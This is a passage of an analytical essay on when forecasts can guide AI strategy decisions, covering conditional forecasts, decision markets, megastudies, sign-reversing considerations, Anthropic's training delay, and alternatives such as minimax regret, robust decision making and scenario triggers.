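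Making the laboratory delay whatever its tests showed would lower the average risk from 6% to 4.5%. But the funder would conclude from the forecasts that delaying raises the risk by three-quarters. If the laboratory delays, there is an 80% chance that the model is dangerous, so the risk is 0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 1.5%, or 6.3%. If it doesn't delay, there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, so the risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%.

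Averaging more forecasts or selecting better forecasters would not correct this. The forecasts of 6.3% and 3.6% are the right answers to the questions the funder asked, so the people who gave them would score well in a tournament.

Some published AI forecasts are already conditional. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the forecasters expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Comparing this with a forecast that assumes a slowdown would not isolate the slowdown's effect. Governments would be more likely to force a slowdown if AI had progressed alarmingly fast, so the two forecasts would describe situations that differ in AI progress as well as policy.

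### The argument over decision markets

Most debate about this problem concerns decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Tesla's board, for example, could open one market on the company's share price if it fires Elon Musk and another on the price if it keeps him. If the first price is higher, the board fires Musk. Traders in the market whose condition isn't met get their money back. Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy.

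*Prediction Markets are Confounded* objected in 2015 that these prices don't measure what a decision causes. The blogger Dynomight revived the objection in 2025 in *Futarchy’s fundamental flaw*. Suppose people trade on the chance of nuclear war if President Trump sends the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They would rightly consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting each other. But they would also infer that Trump was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things, and that added risk isn't an effect of the no-fly zone.

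Letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem, as Dynomight shows with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. When trading ends, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bought contracts on the other coin. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders have a reason to pay more for coin B. Buyers will make money if it always lands heads, and they will get refunds if other traders find out that it always lands tails and its price falls.

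A user of the prediction market site Manifold ran the game, with an announcement of coin B's true nature 24 hours before trading closed. Before the announcement, the price of coin B rose to about 90 cents, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. A price that high makes sense. If the market picks the wrong coin with probability α after the announcement, the fair early price of coin B is

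0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

With no mistakes, this is $1. A price of 90 cents corresponds to a mistake rate of about 14%.

The early price was misleading, as Dynomight had predicted. But the final decision in this game is good. If traders respond correctly to the announcement, the organizer flips coin B when it always lands heads and coin A otherwise, which gives heads about 84% of the time (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6). The danger is that someone will act on the early price before the announcement.

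In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are biased and says the bias arises when new information arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. An organizer can avoid this by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing the time of the decision just before it is made. If the timing is uncertain, the organizer can open a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson agrees that a decision maker needs to know what each option would cause, so the dispute is mainly about how often the two kinds of estimate differ in practice.

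*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that a market's conditional forecast would differ from the action's effect even without inside information. In its example, a market decides whether to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. The statue is a waste of money, but traders may expect the market to approve it only if most of them think the economy is strong. Contracts that pay out if the city builds the statue would be worth more because they pay out in good times. The same reasoning could lead a market to reject a useful bailout because approving it would signal a crisis.

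This argument depends on what traders believe about each other, and there is little evidence for it. Ford once ran internal markets on whether customers would like a proposed feature if the company tested it. Traders were too optimistic about features whose contracts had low prices, perhaps because they assumed that Ford would test only promising ideas. But Ford may have refunded some of those contracts instead of paying out zero, which makes the results hard to interpret.

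Randomizing some decisions would break the link between those choices and what they reveal, but if a coin toss settles only 5% of decisions, the other 95% are still subject to the bias. If officials instead refunded all bets except in the 1% of cases they decided at random, and followed the higher price 80% of the time in the other 99%, a contractor bidding for government work could risk nearly 160 times the value of the contract on pushing up its own price and still expect a profit, because its bets would usually be refunded. Laboratories would also be reluctant to decide a training delay by coin toss, although they could randomize smaller choices, such as which teams try a new safety check first.

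A funder with a panel of advisers can avoid much of this by asking about the effect directly. Advisers can estimate what the risk would be if someone outside the laboratory imposed a delay for unrelated reasons, much as the Covid-19 forecasters did for policies such as mask mandates. A panel has this advantage over a market because it doesn't need an outcome to settle bets, but without one nobody can score its answers. Dynomight still favors more conditional markets, as long as people treat them like observational statistics. In observational data, for example, people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but randomized trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps only a little.

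### How well people forecast the effects of interventions

Researchers can score forecasts of an intervention's effect by running a randomized experiment. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to predict how much 15 treatments, some using pay and others psychological methods, would make people work harder at a task. The experts' average forecast came close to the actual results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. This is much better than averaging mathematically guarantees, and it is good evidence that aggregating forecasts can work for questions about what an action causes.

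As a group, the experts predicted the size of the effects better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments from most to least effective. A forecaster's citations, academic rank and field were also unrelated to accuracy. Someone picking one treatment needs the ranking more than the sizes, so hiring distinguished experts might not have improved the choice.

A larger experiment had a less encouraging result. In 2021, Katherine Milkman and colleagues published a test of four-week programs for getting people to exercise, and impartial judges who forecast the results failed to predict which programs would work best. The experiment was a megastudy, which Duckworth and Milkman (2022) define in *A guide to megastudies* as a study that tests many treatments at the same time in one large sample and measures the same outcome for all of them. Thirty scientists from 15 American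 universities worked in small teams to design the 54 programs, and 61,293 people took part, according to *Megastudies*, a review of the method. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* reports that the best program, which gave members of a fitness chain small rewards for returning to the gym after a missed workout, raised weekly visits by up to 27%.

The two findings are compatible. When many programs have similar effects, small errors are enough to scramble their order, but picking the second- or tenth-best program instead of the best also makes little difference. The judges had several advantages over someone advising on AI strategy. They were forecasting familiar behavior over four weeks, and a comparison group later showed what each program had done. If people have trouble ranking gym programs, a laboratory shouldn't assume that its advisers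 can rank a six-week delay against a three-month delay or a stricter release policy.

Well-supported ideas can also have the opposite of the intended effect. In 63 countries, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested interventions based on psychological theories. One corrected people's mistaken beliefs about how many others share their views on climate change. It had no effect on beliefs, support for climate policy or willingness to share information, and it reduced the effort participants put into planting trees. The researchers discovered this because they had a comparison group.

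### Crucial considerations

A decision about AI can go wrong in more ways than a psychology experiment, because its effects depend on how governments and rival companies respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for an idea or argument that would call for a major change of direction rather than a small adjustment. One such consideration can follow another, as in his example of deciding whether to vote. A person might decide to vote to help the better candidate, then realize that a single vote almost never changes the result. But the stakes of a national election are so large that even a tiny chance of changing the result might justify voting. However, if the election is close enough for one vote to matter, about half the voters prefer the other candidate, so the person may have picked the wrong one.

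Each step reverses the conclusion of the one before, and there may be further steps the person hasn't thought of. A sign reversal is the most serious kind of crucial consideration, because it makes a well-executed action worse than a badly executed one. For example, if a funder pays for research that turns out to help attackers more than defenders, a larger grant does more harm.

Amodei describes a similar tension in Anthropic's strategy. The company hopes to start what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which other laboratories copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. This works better if Anthropic is the leading company, but Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Whether the strategy makes the world safer depends on which effect is larger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor trade, arguing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier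 Essay* (2026) that Anthropic induces its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. Even an accurate forecast of when superintelligence will arrive wouldn't settle this disagreement.

### Averages and yes-or-no choices

Averaging is guaranteed to do at least as well as the typical forecaster under squared error, but that guarantee doesn't cover a choice between acting and not acting. Suppose three advisers put the chance that an action will help at 40%, 45% and 70%. If it doesn't help, it does as much harm as it would have done good, so it is worth taking when the chance is above 50%. The mean is 51.7%, which favors acting, even though two of the three advisers would not act.

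| | The action helps | The action harms |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of the advisers | 0.251 | 0.284 |
| Squared error of the mean | 0.234 | 0.267 |
| Advisers who choose correctly | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Choice based on the mean | Correct | Wrong |

The mean has a lower squared error than the advisers do on average in both columns. But if the action does harm, someone who follows the mean makes a mistake that two of the three advisers would have avoided. The guarantee about squared error doesn't extend to the choice, because the choice depends only on which side of 50% the probability falls. Moving from 45% to 51.7% barely changes the squared error, but it reverses the choice. Following the majority wouldn't provide a guarantee either, since the majority is wrong if the action helps.

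The threshold is 50% only when the possible benefit and harm are the same size. For a benefit *B* and a harm *H*, the action is worth taking in expectation if its chance of helping is above *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm would be three times the benefit, the threshold is 75%, and none of the advisers would act. When all the advisers' estimates are on the same side of the threshold, their mean is too, so averaging can reverse a choice only when the advisers disagree about what to do.

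As with the existential risk tournament's two camps, the mean still suits a funder who thinks that one adviser is right but has no idea which. The expected value of acting is then the average of the advisers' expected values. If the effect is worth either plus or minus 100, that average is about 3.3. The funder gains a little on average by acting, but should expect to be wrong nearly half the time.

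### How overlooked reversals add up

The advisers' probabilities also reflect only the arguments they have thought of. Suppose they correctly judge the sign of an action from everything they know, but have overlooked *k* further considerations. Each independently has a probability *r* of reversing the sign without changing the size of the effect. Two reversals cancel, so the advisers are right whenever an even number of them apply. The probability of that is

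P(right sign) = [1 + (1 − 2*r*)ᵏ] / 2

If three considerations each have a 20% chance of reversing the sign, there is a 51.2% chance that none applies and a 9.6% chance that exactly two do. The advisers therefore have the right sign about 61% of the time.

| Overlooked considerations | Right sign if *r* = 5% | Right sign if *r* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 86% | 61% |
| 5 | 80% | 54% |
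| 10 | 67% | 50.3% |

The action's expected value shrinks even faster than the chance of having the right sign. If each of *k* overlooked considerations independently has probability *r* of reversing the effect, the expected value is multiplied by (1 − 2*r*)ᵏ. For three considerations at 20% each, that factor is 0.216, so an action that seemed likely to save 1,000 lives would save an expected 216. If even one overlooked consideration is as likely to reverse the effect as not, the expected value is zero, no matter how carefully the advisers worked out everything else.

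Nobody knows the right values of *r* and *k* for a training delay, and the formula is rather pessimistic, because many new considerations change the size of an effect without reversing it, and experienced advisers have presumably already found the more obvious reversals. But the formula shows why averaging can't help much here. A hundred advisers who have read the same arguments will tend to overlook the same considerations, so they will share the resulting error. Looking for missing arguments can help more. If someone correctly settles one of the three considerations, the chance of having the right sign rises from 61% to 68%.

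Cluster thinking offers limited protection. Several perspectives may support the same action because none of them accounts for how a rival will respond. A person who weighs them against one another would then be more confident than the evidence justifies. The method works better when one of the perspectives is the rival's.

### The delay at Anthropic

Anthropic's training delay is a good test of how far forecasts can help, because people have already published arguments and estimates on both sides. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining to improve security and alignment, and moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment and other projects. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before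 it uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

The AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that Anthropic's delay of pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. This method has one advantage over a panel's conditional forecast, because a modeler can change the pretraining date and keep everything else the same. Whatever led Anthropic to delay therefore doesn't distort the estimated effect, though the estimate's accuracy still depends on the model.

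Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the transition to much more capable AI, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days. The results are similar but not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. If that model overestimates how fast research continues during a wait, both estimates are too low.

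These are estimates of lost time, which can make the world safer or more dangerous. The delay helps if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix weaknesses that would have let someone steal the weights, or finds alignment problems before they are built into a more capable model. The delay might also set a useful example. Lifland thinks it is good practice for slowing down later, when a longer wait may be necessary. Both benefits could be substantial even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later.

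The main argument that a delay could do harm is that a less careful company might take the lead. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly but only about 60% if another company does, and argues that on those figures it would be a mistake for Anthropic to stop alone. The same figures can show how easily the effect of a shorter delay changes between helpful and harmful. Suppose Anthropic has a 50% chance of leading when it matters most, and a delay lowers this to 45%.

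| What else the delay does | Chance that AI goes well |
|---|---|
| No delay | 70% |
| Delay with no other effect | 69% |
| Delay that raises Anthropic's 80% to 83% | 70.4% |
| Delay that persuades rivals to be more careful, raising their 60% to 62% | 70.1% |

The delay is harmful in the second row and helpful in the last two. It becomes worthwhile once it raises Anthropic's chance of success by about 2.2 percentage points. No forecaster has a record of estimating such quantities that precisely. The drop from 50% to 45% is also an assumption. If dangerous capabilities arrive just a few days later, Anthropic's lead may hardly change. But Amodei, who calls the delay very substantial, would presumably expect a larger change.

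Another commenter, Archimedes, raises the possibility that Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay has little effect, and outsiders are arguing about whether that small effect is positive or negative.

Forecasters could help with several parts of this decision. They could estimate whether another leading company will announce a comparable delay by the summer, and which company will have the most capable public model at the end of 2027. If outside evaluators review the company's security, forecasters could also predict whether they will find that it has improved. These questions all resolve soon enough for organizers to score the answers, and aggregating the forecasts should improve them for the same reasons it improved forecasts of Serbia's candidacy.

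The answers would narrow the argument but not settle it. If no rival slows down and Anthropic loses its lead, the delay looks worse, but only to someone who believes that Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals. If the evaluators find better security, the delay looks better, but the company might have made the same improvements while training. The two probabilities that matter most are how likely AI is to go well under Anthropic and how likely it is to go well under another company. The two camps in the existential risk tournament failed to agree on judgments of this kind.

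Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei wrote, in a passage that Gould and Bostock quote, that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. This disagreement alone could reasonably lead two people who forecast the same length of delay to value it differently.

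### Inaction has a sign too

A laboratory's uncertainty about whether an action would do more good than harm is not by itself a reason to do nothing, because doing nothing also has consequences, and overlooked considerations can reverse those too. If a delay has a 61% chance of being better than training on schedule and a 39% chance of being worse, and the possible benefit and harm are equal, the uncertainty weakens the case for delaying, but delaying is still the better choice in expectation.

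It isn't clear which option counts as doing nothing. Inside Anthropic, it could mean starting to train in November as scheduled, while to someone who worries about the technology it could mean leaving the computers idle. A rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act would therefore favor training or delay depending on who applies it. Anyone who demands 90% confidence that a delay will help should be able to explain why training a more capable model requires less confidence.

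When an action is about as likely to raise risk as to lower it, its more certain effects should count for more. A delay reduces revenue and takes up skilled staff's time whether or not it makes anyone safer, which is a reason against delaying if its effect on risk is nearly unknown. One option may also be easier to undo than the other. Anthropic can begin training in January if the delay turns out to be a mistake, but if it starts before its security is ready and someone steals the weights, it can't recover them.

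## Ways to decide when forecasts deserve only partial trust

A laboratory that can't tell whether a delay would help still has to decide whether to delay. Researchers have developed several decision methods that rely less on probabilities than forecasting does. Like forecasting, each should be judged by whether evidence shows that it improves real decisions.

### Minimax regret

An option's regret in a given case is how much worse it does than the best option in that case. The minimax regret rule is to pick the option whose largest regret across the cases is smallest. Using the rule doesn't require probabilities for the cases.

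Suppose a laboratory considers only two scenarios. In the first, six more weeks of work would fix a serious weakness in its next model. In the second, a careless rival would use those six weeks to take the lead. The risks below are chances of catastrophe, and the regrets are in percentage points.

| Case | Risk if it trains now | Risk if it delays | Regret of training now | Regret of delaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
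| The work fixes a weakness | 8% | 4% | 4 | 0 |
| A rival takes the lead | 7% | 9% | 0 | 2 |
| Worst case | 8% | 9% | 4 | 2 |

The rule favors delaying, because the worst regret from delaying is 2 percentage points, compared with 4 from training now. A laboratory that compared worst outcomes instead would train now, because the worst-case risk is 8% if it trains now and 9% if it delays.

With two options and two cases, minimax regret always gives the same answer as assuming that the cases are equally likely, so it depends on probability more than it seems to. If the laboratory had a probability for the first case, it should delay whenever that probability was above one-third.

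The rule also has the odd property that adding an option the laboratory rejects can reverse its choice between the other two. Suppose the laboratory could speed up its training, for a risk of 13% in the first case and 4% in the second. Speeding up is now the best choice in the second case, so the regret there rises to 5 points for delaying and 3 for training on schedule. The laboratory rejects speeding up, which has a worst regret of 9 points. But training on schedule now has a lower worst regret than delaying, 4 points against 5, so the laboratory switches from delaying to training on schedule.

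Someone also has to decide which cases belong in the table, and its numbers are themselves forecasts of what each choice would cause. The table can include a known way for a delay to do harm, but it leaves out any sign reversal that nobody has thought of. The rule is a standard for choosing and makes no predictions, so no experiment could prove it right, and people have to accept or reject it for reasons like these.

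### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making uses a computer model to test a plan under many different assumptions. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backward, starting with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts run the model hundreds or thousands of times, varying the assumptions, and look for the conditions that make the plan fail. Decision makers then revise the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably under a wide range of assumptions, even if another would do better under the most likely ones.

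In 2005 a water agency in Southern California drew up a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. Two years later RAND, a policy research organization, began testing the plan and eventually ran it through 200 combinations of assumptions. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. It failed in about 120 cases. High costs came only when three things happened together: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

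The agency could reduce the failures to about 30 without changing its first steps by checking the gap between supply and demand every five years and acting if the gap grew too large. It chose this plan and added extra water recycling and storage, and the combined plan failed in 25 cases.

These results come from the model of California's water supply, so they don't show that the new plan is better unless the model is roughly right. They also depend on which combinations the analysts ran. A plan that fails in 25 of 200 cases has a 12.5% chance of failing only if all the cases are equally likely.

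RAND also applied the method in 2007, when Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would give uninsured property owners nothing after a large attack. RAND varied that assumption and 16 others, and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about compensation. Congress renewed it. Lempert and colleagues credit the analysis with a significant contribution to the debate, but they helped develop the method, and Congress might have renewed the guarantee anyway.

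Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, recalls an argument at RAND in 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands. Skeptics challenged the combat modelers to predict the war. The modelers declined, saying their models provided insight, not predictions, and the skeptics wondered what such insight was worth. Lempert thinks they should have asked whether the models could help the British choose which forces to bring. That is a better question, but answering it takes evidence too. Lempert reports some laboratory and field evaluations of robust decision making and says the method needs many more.

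An analyst could vary the assumptions in the AI Futures Project's model to find conditions in which a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by much more than three days. But no accepted model converts lost time into a change in the chance of catastrophe, so the analyst would have to invent that conversion, which is the most important step.

### Scenarios with early warnings

Scenario planners often work without a numerical model. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, turned to imagined futures after attempts to calculate a nuclear strategy went badly. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes an early RAND model that recommended sending old bombers without bombs to overwhelm Soviet air defenses. Kahn hoped that scenarios would give planners "ersatz experience" of a kind of war nobody had fought.

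A set of scenarios can cover such a wide range of outcomes that it gives planners little guidance. In 2020 RAND published four scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from triumph to implosion. Scoblic and Tetlock propose attaching clusters of short-range questions to such scenarios, to show early which one is unfolding. For a triumphant China, they suggested asking whether China would control the island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. Officials could act on changes in the forecasts before the outcomes were known. For example, the US Navy would want to know if good forecasters raised the chance of China controlling Itu Aba from 10% to 20%.

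A forecasting question helps us judge between scenarios only if its answer is more likely in one scenario than in another. Taiwan kept Itu Aba, and China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023, but both results were likely under all four scenarios, so we learn little about 2050 from them.

Suppose a laboratory thinks that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. A certain milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by next year if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. If the milestone arrives, the probability of fast progress rises to 75%. If three such milestones arrived, it would rise to 96%, but only if they were independent within each scenario.

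Researchers have already tried something similar to question clusters for AI risk, but neither the 2022 existential risk tournament nor its follow-up produced short-term questions that could resolve much of the disagreement about catastrophe. Question clusters may be more useful for tracking how fast AI is improving than for judging whether it will be dangerous.

Planners can also pick the wrong questions. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) notes that journalists ignored the 2012 paper on CRISPR, the gene-editing technique that won its discoverers a Nobel Prize eight years later. Scoblic and Tetlock hope that a varied set of questions will keep planners from relying too much on any one event, as a diversified portfolio protects an investor.

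Organizations have begun to combine scenario planning with forecasting. *Future Indices*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes a simplified version for the forecasting platform Foretell. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a longer procedure that RAND and Metaculus developed. In this procedure, planners choose forecasting questions for the value of the information the answers would provide, and reconsider their scenarios when an answer contradicts a key assumption. The approach is still exploratory. Scoblic and Tetlock note forecasters' complaint that scenario planning lacks consistent evidence of its benefits, and they offer no test of the combined method.

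### Setting triggers in advance

Decision makers can also act in stages, taking a first step and naming in advance the evidence that will make them reconsider, as the water agency did with its five-year checks. This works better for delaying a training run than for releasing a model's weights, which nobody can reverse.

In their 2026 review for RAND of forecasts of human-level AI, Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for AI policy. Two examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume a long wait for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues state that language models did the primary drafting of the review, while people directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text.

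The same review warns against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, without any dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully predict. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger requires a review rather than a particular action, although a laboratory under commercial pressure can then conduct the review and carry on as before.

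A trigger also has to come early enough to leave time to act. Suppose the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every six months, and a government needs two years to pass a law. The government has to start work on the law when AI can complete tasks only one-sixteenth as long as the ones it is worried about, and the danger may look remote then. So choosing a trigger requires a forecast of AI progress, even though staged action was meant to make such forecasts less important. Sarma and colleagues recognize this problem for jobs, where governments can wait for layoffs before paying benefits but need years to build the programs that pay them.

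The review's broader advice is to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as exact estimates to optimize around. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. Sarma and colleagues suggest preparing for the early arrival of human-level AI in the same way, and investing first in things that would be useful whether it comes in 2030 or 2050, such as government expertise and the ability to evaluate models. They consider trends in computing power and investment more reliable signals than predictions of specific dates.

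A government can't prepare fully for every plausible scenario, and dividing a budget among them requires some view of how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe, and that many of their own recommendations would take effect too late if human-level AI arrives within a few years.

### Policies that help even if the risk is small

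In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high.

A policy can help whether the risk of catastrophe is high or negligible, yet be far too weak if the risk is high. Suppose the risk is 10%, and a cheap measure that also improves ordinary computer security would cut it to 9.9%, while an expensive one would cut it to 5%. The expensive measure fails Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement because it would be a waste if the risk were negligible. Under their rule, the lowest risk estimate therefore determines which policies are acceptable, much as the highest does under a worst-case rule.

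In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose a broad range of defenses, of which aligning AI models is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely entirely on making models safe or stopping their spread. They also want to reform institutions, for example by finding ways to test new drugs faster as AI speeds up their discovery.

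Resilience is useful across much of the range of estimates. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is better off whether AI makes such attacks common or rare, and whichever company's model the attacker used. Resilience would be little help against an AI capable of killing everyone, so the reader's objection still applies to the highest estimates.

Their position also relies on a forecast that human and organizational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. If so, institutions have some time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and speed up progress, and they have begun testing for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and a success would be a good reason to reconsider how much time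 institutions have.

### Whether an average beats one person's reasoning

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to different methods and compared the results on hundreds of scored questions. No method for deciding without trusted forecasts has evidence that good. People who favor aggregation can argue that a laboratory has to decide somehow, and that if it doesn't average its advisers' views, it may follow one person's chain of reasoning, which has no record on AI strategy either. Karnofsky's case for cluster thinking relies partly on this comparison.

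There is fairly good evidence that combined forecasts beat typical individual ones, since they did so in both the Good Judgment Project and the 2022 tournament. Individual experts have done poorly at predicting AI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed.

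But this is only a reason to prefer an average to a typical adviser's number, and a sound argument can still be better than the average. Suppose one of ten advisers notices that the planned safety work can't begin until the new model has finished training. The other nine haven't noticed this and think a six-week delay will probably help. The first adviser's discovery should settle the matter, but a plain average gives that adviser's forecast only a tenth of the weight. The panel could avoid this by discussing its reasons before averaging, as the best tournament teams did.

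Critics of aggregation reply that a weakly supported number can displace better analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking probabilities, which policymakers then turn back into vague impressions. Their example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the Federal Trade Commission called her outlook techno-optimistic because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. Even *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which Tetlock co-wrote, describes forecasting tournaments as "misaligned with the goal" of producing forecasts of existential risk that people can act on.

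The terrorism insurance dispute shows how this can happen without a panel. Two government agencies produced a definite cost estimate that depended on one doubtful assumption. Varying that assumption showed that the conclusion could reverse. Averaging the agencies' figures would have left the assumption in place.

How much relying on a forecast harms a funder's decision depends on what the funder would have done without it. If the alternative was to trust the most confident adviser, a forecasting panel's average is probably an improvement. If the funder could have paid an engineer to find out what safety work is possible before training begins, the engineer's answer may be more useful than ten probability estimates. A funder who can afford both should get the engineer's answer first, so that the panel can use it.
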